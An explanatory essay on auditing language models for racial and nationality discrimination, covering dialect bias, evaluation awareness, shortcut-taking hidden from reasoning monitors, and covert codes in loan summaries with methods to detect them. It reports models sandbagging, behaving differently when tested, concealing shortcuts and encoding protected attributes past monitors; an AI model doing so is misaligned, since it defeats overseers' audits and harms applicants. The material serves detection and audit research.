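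The 12 models tested linked African American English to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often for a defendant who spoke it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, associated positive adjectives with African Americans when the researchers named the group, but negative adjectives with the dialect. The training had improved the models' explicit statements about race without removing the bias against the dialect.

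Dialect is an imperfect signal of race, since informal spelling could make any writer seem less employable. Hofmann and colleagues tested this explanation with Appalachian English and with texts containing errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard writing could not explain their results.

Newer models still penalise the dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, in early 2026. All 19 called people with black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average. But when he rewrote self-introductions in African American English, all 19 called the writer hireable less often, by an average of 30 points. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often look for but not the less visible one. This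 fits the results, though he had only 15 pairs of introductions, and the models had little else to judge the writer by.

Naming the dialect in the prompt doesn't reliably reduce bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the same tweets in both dialects for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap between the dialects' ratings usually grew when the models saw the two versions together, and for two of the three models it grew further when the prompt named the dialects.

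These tests may partly detect confusion. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how likely ten models were to describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate with various adjectives. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin made negative adjectives more likely, while standard Nigerian English made them less likely. Since both Nigerian varieties suggest the same nationality, prestige seems to matter as well as identity. But Pidgin made the models more likely to describe a roommate as both "loud" and "quiet", which is not a coherent stereotype. The dialect effects were also only modestly larger than the effects of a trivial change, such as saying that someone likes blue instead of red.

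The evidence for a dialect penalty is strong when the model has only a short text to judge, but much weaker when it has a detailed file. The complaints Priest tested were full of relevant facts, and writing style made little difference to the average outcome, but he did not test African American English.

### What is easier to test in a model?

If a model has no memory of earlier requests, an auditor can send it the same CV 200 times, varying only the name, and show that the name affects the decision on that particular application. Paired tests of human employers can rarely do this, because an employer would notice the repeated CV.

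Auditors can also test thousands of pairs and check whether their test works by planting a bias of known size. When Vohra and Ravikiran added an artificial disparity of 0.50 to their medical rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they added 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. Their failure to find bias in the original rankings is therefore evidence against a large effect but does little to rule out a small one.

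With some models, the auditor can read the probability of "yes" as well as the final answer. Suppose a model gives a strong applicant a 98% probability of "yes" under a white name and 90% under a black one. At temperature zero it accepts both, so a test that recorded only decisions would find no difference. Probabilities also weaken the objection that a gap in callbacks may depend on where the employer's threshold falls, since the auditor can compare scores before any threshold applies.

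Auditors should still vary the quality of the applications. Wang and colleagues found that aligned models gave women and black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience, but penalised them more when the CV listed no work experience. Auditors also need to report both probabilities and decisions, because a difference in probabilities may never change a decision.

### What remains difficult

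Names can signal more than race to a model, just as they can to an employer. Ul Haq and colleagues found that Asian names slightly lowered the scores that JEV, a specialised decision model, gave candidates, but stating that the candidate was Asian had almost no effect. They used only two names per group for most comparisons, so the particular names could explain the difference. Using many names and checking whether the result depends on any one of them reduces this problem but doesn't separate race from class.

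The test file may also differ from the files a model is given in real use. Few real CVs contain a block stating the applicant's race, and a model may recognise such a file as a test. The order of the candidates can also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. An auditor who always listed the white name first would have mistaken this effect for racial bias.

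A more basic limitation is that name-swap tests can miss proxies for race. If an auditor changes only the name, both versions keep the same college, postcode and writing style, so any effect these have cancels out. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer an applicant's group from college affiliations and become biased as a result, without mentioning it in their written reasoning. A model that ignores a stated race could therefore pass a name-swap test and still disadvantage black applicants through their colleges. The auditor could swap the colleges as well, but would then have to decide whether the model was responding to race or to the quality of the education.

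## What happens when the audited party can recognise or anticipate a test?

A landlord who suspects that a caller is a tester can treat that caller well and carry on turning other people away. An employer who spots a made-up résumé can throw it out whatever name is on it. Either way, the auditor will usually underestimate discrimination. If landlords recognise a share *d* of the tests and treat everyone alike in those, then

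measured gap = (1 − *d*) × true gap

A true gap of 10 points would look like 6 if landlords recognised 40% of the tests and treated both testers equally in them. It could look smaller still if they favoured the minority tester instead.

Audit designers therefore try to make their testers and applications look ordinary. Oh and Yinger explain that researchers give testers plausible backgrounds and leave enough time between the two enquiries to avoid suspicion. Not telling testers the study's purpose may also keep them from revealing it. Sending each landlord a single email removes the most obvious clue, a second enquiry much like the first. But the researcher then can't compare two replies from the same landlord. Differences between landlords, such as how often they answer email, then add noise, so the study needs a larger sample.

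Landlords and employers seldom tell researchers when they notice a test, so the evidence on how often this happens is mostly indirect. In *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021) audited mortgage loan officers, some of whom received several messages from members of an uncommon minority group. When the researchers excluded these officers, the estimated discrimination was two to three times as large, so the repeated messages had probably revealed the study.

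By the formula above, between half and two-thirds of loan officers would have had to recognise the study and treat everyone alike. That is a large share, so some may have overcompensated, or the smaller sample may have exaggerated the difference. Studies that use common black and white names are probably less exposed to this problem, because employers regularly hear from both groups.

An audit can still be useful when the audited party expects it. The Area Temps settlement required at least five unannounced calls from fake clients. An agency that knows such calls are coming but can't tell them from calls from real clients has a reason to refuse every discriminatory order.

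### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model a conversation transcript and asking whether it came from a test or real use. Needham and colleagues made the first broad measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to test nine leading models.

The results are given as an AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts where a model used tools to carry out a task.

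Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They used 20 questions, including four from the 2025 study. One was whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone in the real world. For each model they kept the best combination of up to five questions, because questions that suited one model could do little better than chance on another. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones. All three have released stronger models since, so these figures are probably too low for current systems. Larger models also seem to be better at detecting tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025).

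These scores show what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not check. The models may also have been responding partly to style. Every judging model rated conversations written by one Claude model as more like real use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores.

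Developers also count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought. Li and colleagues note that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of any of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. The activations could differ just because test prompts are written differently, so this is limited evidence that the models recognise tests.

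Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on pre-release tests, gives a more specific example. In a simulated conversation lasting many months, the model declined to make major decisions for a user who had become dependent on it, and encouraged the user to see a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but a tool that translates the model's activations into words described the conversation as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Such translations can be wrong. Anthropic also mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the example doesn't show how often the model recognises a test.

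Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that an earlier model in the series had hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the risk of gaming the grader was high. This awareness was almost always unspoken.

### Why a clean result can be weak evidence

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model discriminates. A fair model passes the audit 95% of the time, and a biased model that behaves as usual passes 10% of the time. The value of a pass then depends on what a biased model does when it recognises the test:

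| If it is biased and recognises the test, the model | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as usual | 10% | 2.6% |
| Hides the bias half the time | 52.5% | 12.1% |
| Always hides the bias | 95% | 20% |

In the last row, the auditor has learned nothing from the test. The chance that the model is biased is still 20%, and repeating the test a thousand times wouldn't change it.

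Developers have started to acknowledge this problem. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when facing a difficult or impossible task. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

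In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of tests designed to induce Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail or murder someone or frame them for a crime, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. The model's outputs had often identified the scenarios as tests. Since the scenarios were all variations on three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had recognised them even when its outputs didn't mention a test. The loan officers may have spotted the study by Balfe and colleagues for a similar reason, since an unusual message is more suspicious the second time.

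A bad test result can also mislead, because a model that treats a test as having no real consequences might behave worse in it than in real use. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 seemed to treat its environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic looked for this in 800 transcripts of biological, chemical and cybersecurity tests, 500 of them from a version of the model without the usual training to refuse. Another model rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. If 0.4% of transcripts had contained visible sandbagging, a random sample of 800 would have missed it only about 4% of the time. But a plausible wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly, so this check mainly rules out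 obvious sandbagging. An auditor who uses one model to search another's text for hidden signals has the same problem, because the searching model could detect signals and not report them.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Developers have mostly reported small effects of test awareness in ordinary tests. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that evaluation awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". In the coding tasks Digital Applied describes, hidden awareness of grading changed how the model presented its work, for example by leading it to add hedges, but did not change the code itself.

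Experiments on a model's internals suggest larger effects. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with recognising a test and found that the model then cooperated more with misuse. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which similar interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour. Models may therefore behave well in ordinary tests partly because they recognise them, although suppressing those activations could also have weakened something else, such as general caution.

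None of these results concerns hiring or lending, but Karvonen and Marks found that models showed bias in hiring once the prompt included realistic details. The models may have recognised the simpler prompts as tests, though the strict quota in the realistic prompts could also explain the difference.

It probably matters whether the model can tell what a test is for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet often identified the exact purpose of a test of its behaviour. An otherwise normal CV that signals race through a name reveals less about the test's purpose than one that states the applicant's race.

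Developers who anticipate a test can also prepare a model for it, even if the model doesn't recognise the test. If they know that auditors swap names, they can train the model until the swap makes no difference. Törnberg suggested a similar explanation for why models penalised dialect but not names.

Another possibility is that training teaches a model to do whatever its grader favours. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a way to measure this. They used invented documents to teach a model what its grader favoured and what another authority, such as the law, favoured, then checked which one its behaviour followed. They repeated the test at different stages of reinforcement learning to see whether the balance shifted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.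 One attempt on one model can't settle the matter, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this result.

### Adapting to a penalty

According to Time, before such requests were illegal, a company could phone an employment agency and say, "Don't send me any blacks." After the requests became illegal, some companies switched to code words like those in Interplace's job orders.

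A Google training run offers a partial parallel. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task, like the ten tests that all used an already sorted list. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

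| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcut-related words in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Someone who monitored only the words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common. If the first row is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80.

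In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the penalised run was small and not part of any model that Google released. The loan experiment provides weaker evidence, because the model left nationality out of its summaries even when training rewarded mentioning it.

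With both employers and models, pressure fell most heavily on the open sign of the conduct, and some of the conduct continued without it. But the employers who adopted codes knew what the law prohibited and wanted to get round it. Training can produce silence without any such intention, by making text that mentions shortcuts less likely. Staff also used "Talk to Mary" to tell a colleague whom to send, whereas a model that doesn't mention a shortcut need not be communicating anything to anyone. Its silence is closer to the case of the lender who helped only the white couple and left no trace of it in the minority couple's file.

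The remedies differ too. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, because monitors can learn more from the reasoning if the model has no incentive to censor it. Nobody would propose the equivalent for discrimination, which would be to legalise discriminatory job orders so that investigators could read them.

### Making tests look like real use

The simplest remedy is to discard every run in which the model mentions a test, but this keeps the runs in which it recognised the test without saying so. A better approach is to make the test resemble real use. Li and colleagues describe one way to do this, proposed in 2025 by Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI. The auditor takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model write a new one. To test for discrimination, the auditor could do the same with a real job application and change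 only the name.

An audit can work even if the model sometimes suspects a test, as long as the audit looks about as suspicious as ordinary use. Suppose a model discriminates unless it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 90% of audits and 20% of real conversations. It will discriminate in 10% of audits and 80% of real conversations, so the audit will show only an eighth of the true gap. If more realistic material cuts suspicion during audits to 30%, the audit will show seven-eighths of the gap.

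Tests built from real conversations still contain clues that they are tests. Li and colleagues removed and regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, but which model wrote the original replies accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. A model might therefore notice that it didn't write the earlier replies. An edited application can also contain contradictions, such as a new name above the original applicant's email address. If the task involves sending messages or moving money, the auditor has to simulate the outside world, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal the test.

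Outside auditors also usually need the developer or the company using the model to give them access to real traffic, and that traffic contains few examples of rare situations. Tests built from a hiring system's logs could cover thousands of ordinary applicants and still include no one from a small minority group. The auditor would then have to invent applicants from that group, and a model that receives several unusual applications in one session may identify them as possible tests, much as the loan officers seem to have done.

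## How can an auditor tell that a model's summary carries a protected attribute?

When one model summarises an application and another uses the summary to make a decision, the summary can pass on the applicant's race or nationality without stating it. Swapping the name on the original application can reveal the name's overall effect on decisions, but not whether that effect came through the summary. To find that out, the auditor has to test the summary itself. The summary may carry the attribute by accident, or because training rewarded the model for putting it there.

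### Leakage that nobody asked for

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, studied the accidental case. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés without names for social workers in New York. They made four versions of each, with a typically white, black, Asian or Hispanic name, for a total of 1,000. Five small models each summarised all of them. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, scored each summary from 1 to 10, and a score of 9 or more counted as an interview.

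When Llama-2-7B wrote the summaries, the highest and lowest interview rates among the groups differed by 5.2 percentage points, and white applicants did better than black and Hispanic ones. The larger model could see the names, so it might have been reacting to them. To check, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and added the names only before the decision. The interview rates then ranged from 36.4% to 38.4%, a gap of 2 points. They concluded that the summaries were the main source of the difference.

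That is plausible, but the experiment was small. At an interview rate of about 38%, the highest and lowest rates among four groups of 250 unrelated applicants would differ by about 6 points through luck alone. Luck matters less here because all four groups had the same résumés, but the summariser's wording still varied at random from run to run. In the main experiment it summarised each résumé four times, once per name, while in the check the four names seem to have shared one summary. Part of the drop from 5.2 to 2 points could therefore come from less random variation. Summarising each résumé four times without a name would show how large that part was.

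Two summaries of the same résumé by Qwen2-7B, another of the five models, illustrate what leakage can look like. Neither mentions ethnicity. The summary for "John Harris" was 1,009 characters long and called him "dedicated and compassionate", while the one for "Diego Hernandez" was 733 characters long and called him only "dedicated". Harris got an interview and Hernandez did not.

A single pair of summaries could easily differ by chance, but over many pairs an auditor can compare average length and warmth, and how often job-relevant words appear. Zollo and colleagues found that models with larger differences on these measures also tended to produce larger gaps in interview rates, although five models are too few to establish a link.

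ROUGE, a common measure of summary quality, would have missed the problem. It scores a summary by how much of its wording matches a reference summary. Each model's scores differed by at most 0.02 across the four groups, and Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a company that relied on ROUGE might have chosen it. Hernandez's summary scored higher than Harris's.

Checking that the summaries leave out names is not enough either. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines how the framing of résumé summaries varies with applicants' names, which differ by race and sex. In its data, 99.6% of summaries omitted the first name, and none included a surname or a gendered pronoun, so an auditor would still have had to compare how the summaries described people.

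### A summary that training rewards for leaking

In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, leaking nationality increased the model's overall reward. After the model wrote a summary, a monitoring model rated from 0 to 10 how much the summary discussed nationality, and the training program deducted up to one point accordingly. The model later gained a point if its decision matched the label and lost a point if it did not.

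A model that used only cash flow would be right 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. To do better, it needed the applicant's nationality, which it could get only from the summary when it made the decision. Training adjusted the summaries according to the total reward, so any wording that helped with the later decision became more likely. A coded summary would receive a higher reward than a neutral one as long as the monitor didn't detect the code.

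The trained model's reward rose well above 0.4, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002. Farquhar and colleagues then swapped the nationality on each application and kept the original label. The reward fell sharply, which confirms that the decisions depended on nationality.

The model used selective emphasis as well as gloomy adjectives. One unfavourable summary dwelt on the applicant's missing credit history and the unknown purpose of the loan, although every application in the data lacked this information. An auditor who checked that summary line by line would have found no false statement.

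The trained model's lead over an outside model without the loan training grew during training. By the end, the reward fell by about half when the outside model made the decisions from the same summaries. Farquhar and colleagues inferred from the growing lead that the trained model had replaced its public code with a more private one.

The size of the final loss is weaker evidence for a private code than it may seem. The outside model also lost about half of the reward in the version of the training that produced neutral summaries, which contained no code. The gap arose because the trained model had become better at judging applications by cash flow. If the trained model earned the maximum of 0.4, the outside model earned about 0.2, so they were right 70% and about 60% of the time, respectively.

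The loss grew during training, partly because the outside model's own results got worse, and this is better evidence for a private code. But the code was probably not wholly private. If the trained model was always right and the outside model earned half as much, the outside model was still right 75% of the time, more than cash flow alone allows.

### Predicting the attribute from the text

The most direct test is to try to predict the applicant's nationality from the summary alone. The auditor collects summaries of people whose nationality is known, trains a classifier on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the training summaries could be misleading, because the classifier may have memorised their accidental features.

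*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found that demographic attributes were highly recoverable from the text. It treats this as a precondition for biased hiring rather than direct evidence of it. The same applies to summaries, because a decision-maker who sees only the summary can discriminate by an attribute only if the summary carries it, and may ignore the attribute even then.

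In the loan data, accuracy above 50% would not be evidence of a code, because cash flow is a proxy for nationality. The auditor can avoid this problem by having the model summarise each application twice, once as Welsh and once as English, and asking the classifier which summary is which. The finances are identical within each pair, so if nationality had no effect on the summaries, the classifier would be right about half the time. With 400 pairs, it would get 220 or more right by luck only about once in 40 attempts.

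The result also depends on whether the auditor trains a classifier or just asks a model to guess. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on a version of the loan task until its decisions were about 90% accurate. They then asked both the trained model and its original version to name each applicant's nationality from the trained model's summaries. The trained model was right 44% of the time and the original 46%, no better than a coin toss.

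Yet both models made the right loan decision from those summaries 88% of the time. Nationality determined the right decision, so an auditor who recorded each "accept" as "Welsh" would have identified nationality with 88% accuracy, compared with 70% from cash flow. The summaries therefore contained information about nationality, but neither model connected a favourable summary with being Welsh. A classifier trained on summaries labelled with nationality could learn that connection.

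A classifier can detect private codes as well as public ones, because an auditor can train it without knowing the convention behind a code. Training requires enough labelled examples and a pattern the classifier can learn, and some schemes leave no statistical trace in the text.

### Rewriting the text

If a code depends on particular words or formatting, rewriting the summary should destroy it. The auditor has another model reword the summary while keeping the same facts, then gives both versions to the decision-maker. If the decisions change, the original wording may have carried information beyond those facts.

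According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has used a more elaborate version of this test on the reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The test takes two copies of the model from before the reinforcement learning in question and trains one on the original reasoning and the other on a rewording of it. If both copies then perform equally well, the original wording probably contained no useful code, assuming the rewording removed any code that was there.

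Anwar and colleagues tested that assumption by planting six codes for nationality in loan summaries. Two used formatting, two used word choice or grammar, and two used content, meaning which facts a summary raised or how it interpreted them. For each code, they trained a model to write coded summaries and make decisions from them. Before any rewriting, these models got every decision right.

They then tried two rewriters, one that made light changes and kept all the details, and one instructed to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden message. The light rewriter fully removed only one code, which used wording. The aggressive one weakened all the formatting and wording codes. Neither did much to the two codes carried by content, where accuracy was still 95% and 100% after aggressive rewriting. This is to be expected, because a rewriter that preserves meaning also preserves a code that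 consists of meaning. The slanted tone in the loan experiment is a code of this kind, so rewriting would probably not remove it.

Aggressive rewriting also lost or distorted relevant content in 16% of sampled summaries, according to a model that Anwar and colleagues used to compare the versions before and after. In one case the rewriter turned annual expenses into monthly ones, a twelvefold error. On summaries that contained no code, aggressive rewriting reduced a decision-maker's accuracy from 67% to 59% on applicants who should be rejected, because vaguer wording hid facts such as high expenses.

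If a decision changes after rewriting, the cause could be a lost fact instead of a lost code. If it doesn't change, the code may have survived. To tell lost facts from lost codes, an auditor can delete the nationality from some applications before the model summarises them, so that the model has no nationality to encode. If rewriting changes decisions as often for these summaries as for the others, lost facts are probably the cause.

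### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose the steganographic gap, which compares how much a text helps the receiver with how much it helps a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the code. The measure requires neither a rewriter nor a sample of text known to be innocent.

The auditor first chooses a task with known right answers, such as predicting the correct loan decision. Let *X* be the information both readers have anyway, and let *Z* be the text under suspicion. Let *U*(*X*) be the best score a reader can achieve without the text, and *U*(*X*, *Z*) the best score with it. The text's value to the receiver is then

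*I*ᵣ = *U*ᵣ(*X*, *Z*) − *U*ᵣ(*X*)

and its value to the sentinel, *I*ₛ, has the same form. The steganographic gap is the difference:

Δ = *I*ᵣ − *I*ₛ

Suppose both readers are right 50% of the time without the text. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The text raises the receiver's accuracy by 40 percentage points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points.

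Subtracting the starting scores matters because one reader may already be better at the task. If the text raised the receiver's score from 70% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 70%, the receiver would still be ahead by 20 points. The text would have helped both equally, so the gap would be zero.

A gap of 5 points means something different when a text is worth 50 points to the receiver than when it is worth only 5. The normalised gap therefore divides by the receiver's gain:

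Δ / *I*ᵣ = 1 − *I*ₛ / *I*ᵣ

In the 90% and 60% example, the normalised gap is 1 − 10/40, or 0.75, which means the sentinel gains only a quarter as much from the text as the receiver does. For the model trained to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, the gap was 0.70 when the sentinel had no training in the code. The receiver gained 50 points from the text, which implies that the sentinel gained about 15.

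The normalised gap is undefined if the text doesn't help the receiver, and unstable if it helps only slightly. The ordinary gap also needs a fair number of texts, because it combines four estimated scores. If we treat those scores as independent, the 30-point gap in the example would have a margin of error of about 13 points with 200 texts and about 6 points with 1,000.

### Six private codes and a public one

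For the six planted codes, Anwar and colleagues trained a sentinel on 1,500 ordinary loan summaries. It made the right decision on 68.2% of new ordinary summaries, close to the 70% achievable from cash flow. Each receiver was right on all of its own coded summaries, so a sentinel that could use the financial information but not the code should be about 30 points less accurate. The readers saw only the summaries, so the gap was the difference in their accuracy.

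| Kind of code | Receiver's accuracy after light rewriting | Receiver's accuracy after aggressive rewriting | Gap on the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Formatting | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| Wording | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Wording | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| Content | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
| Content | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The gap exposed all six codes, including the two content codes that rewriting missed. Two of the gaps were much larger than 30 points because the sentinel did no better than chance. With one formatting code, the unfamiliar style of the summaries had lowered the sentinel's accuracy. When it restated each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2% and the gap fell to about 35 points. Restating didn't help with the content code that had the 48-point gap. Those summaries also contained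 misleading claims that the receiver had learned to ignore, so Anwar and colleagues consider that gap genuine.

The test conditions were favourable because the researchers had planted clean, consistent codes and knew that each receiver could read its own. A code that emerges by itself during training may be fainter or combine several kinds of mark. The results show that the gap can reveal codes that rewriting misses, but not how often it would in practice.

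The model with the public code gave a very different result. Anwar and colleagues used a smaller model than Farquhar and colleagues, and it didn't develop the slanted tone on its own. They first rewarded it for writing warmly about Welsh applicants and coldly about English ones, without mentioning nationality, and then gave it the ordinary loan training.

The trained model and the original version were both 88% accurate when using the resulting summaries. The summaries raised the trained model's accuracy by 11 points and the original's by about 22, because the original had been less accurate without them. The normalised gap was therefore 1 − 22/11, or −1.

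An auditor who stopped there would have cleared a system that treated people differently because of their nationality. A gap of zero can mean there is no code, or that everyone can read it. An English applicant who is refused a loan is no better off if an outsider could have read the slant in the summary.

A public code may do more harm, because it can influence readers who had no part in the training. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the summariser based on the decisions of a separate model without the loan training. The summariser learned to convey nationality through tone, which made the separate model's decisions depend on nationality. A human loan officer who relied on such summaries might be swayed in the same way.

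An audit for discrimination therefore has to look beyond the gap, for example by swapping the nationality on the original application. Like the recruits' names in the BBR case, the outcomes can reveal an effect without anyone deciphering the code. On the loan task, the tests differ mainly in how they respond to public and private codes:

| Test | Public code, such as a colder tone | Private code | Common cause of a false alarm |
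|---|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to predict nationality | Can find it | Can find it if the pattern is learnable | Finances that also predict nationality |
| Rewrite the summary and compare decisions | Probably misses it, since the tone survives | Finds it only if rewriting removes the mark | Facts lost in rewriting |
| Compare the receiver with a sentinel | Finds no gap | Can find it | A sentinel that is bad at the task |
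| Swap the nationality and compare decisions | Finds it if it affects decisions | Finds it if the real receiver decides | Random variation between runs |

### What the sentinel test depends on

The gap depends on the task the auditor chooses. Anwar and colleagues showed this with a simple cipher that scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone. There was almost no gap when the task was to answer a maths question, because the sentinel could follow the numbers, but the gap was large when the task was to say whether the reasoning mentioned being tested. They suggest using a range of tasks based on specific threats, which helps only if one of the tasks is close to what the code is used for.

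The readers also need the right background information. Suppose a clerk marks applications with a dot that means "reject" on odd dates and "accept" on even ones. If the auditor removes the dates, even the receiver can't interpret the dot, and there will be no gap. Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A model could change what its signal means depending on whether it believes it is being tested, as the clerk does with the date.

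The auditor also has to be able to replay the text, giving both readers the same summary and scoring their responses without causing real consequences. The effect has to appear during the test. A loan summary meets these conditions easily because the response is an immediate "accept" or "reject", but a note that a model saves and acts on weeks later may not.

Choosing the sentinel is harder. A less able sentinel can produce a gap where there is no code, and a sentinel can also fail for reasons unrelated to ability. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher, then had other models look for a secret in the text. After the most training, the normalised gap was 1.00 with GPT-5 as the sentinel but 0.20 with the original GPT-4.1. GPT-5 had often returned an empty answer, which made the text appear completely unreadable to it.

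A sentinel can also be too similar to the receiver. An exact copy would know the code, so the gap would be zero. A reasonable choice is the receiver model from before the suspect training, together with several unrelated models. Whether a code counts as private depends partly on how long the sentinel reasons. When Anwar and colleagues made their sentinels reason for longer about the coin-flip texts, the sentinels worked out the meaning of "Sun" and "Moon" more often and the gap shrank.

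Finally, the audit depends on the receiver performing as well as it can. In the worked example, a receiver that deliberately scored 60% instead of 90% would reduce the gap to zero. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to hide. A receiver that ignored the text completely would look suspicious, so it would have to match the sentinel's performance, which the auditor can make difficult by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

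That argument is weak for the loan task. A receiver could hide a code by deciding on cash flow alone. It would then be right about 70% of the time, like any competent sentinel, without any information about the sentinel. A better safeguard is to compare the receiver's answers in the audit with its logged decisions from real use. If it was right about 90% of the time in real use but only 70% when the auditor replayed the same summaries, it was probably hiding the code during the audit. A classifier that predicts nationality from logged summaries avoids the problem because that test doesn't involve the receiver.

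## What can an examination of a model's internals add?

The tests so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor with a copy of the model can also record its activations while it processes an application and look for information about the applicant's race in them. Developers can do this with their own models, but anyone else needs the developer's permission or an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that training produced.

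### Reading an attribute with a linear probe

At any given layer, auditors often use the activations for the last token before the answer, because by then the model has combined information from the whole application. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns these several thousand numbers into one score:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The *h*s are the activations. The auditor sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training the probe on labelled applications, so that those with black names tend to score above zero and those with white names below.

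As with a classifier trained on summaries, a probe's accuracy is meaningful only on new files, preferably with names that were not in its training data. A probe with 4,000 weights, trained on 500 applications, could almost always separate the two groups perfectly within those 500 applications, even if the labels were random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also recommends training a second probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first one's.

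A successful probe shows that the activations carry race, which is to be expected if the file includes a name. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma-2-9B matched names to races correctly 88% to 95% of the time, depending on the question's format. But the probe doesn't show whether the model uses race in its decision. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes to test this by removing from the activations whatever the probe responds to, then letting the model finish. If the output changes, the model was probably using the attribute, though the removal may have damaged something else. An unchanged output doesn't rule this out, because the model may have had a second copy of the information.

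### Changing the activations by steering

Steering adds something to the activations instead of removing it. To find out what to add, the auditor takes *N* pairs of files that differ only in the name and averages the difference in their activations at one layer:

μ = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ,black − *h*ᵢ,white)

The auditor then runs the model on a file with a white name, pauses at that layer, and replaces the activations *h* with

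*h*′ = *h* + αμ

where α is the strength of the push. A negative α pushes a file the other way, towards white names.

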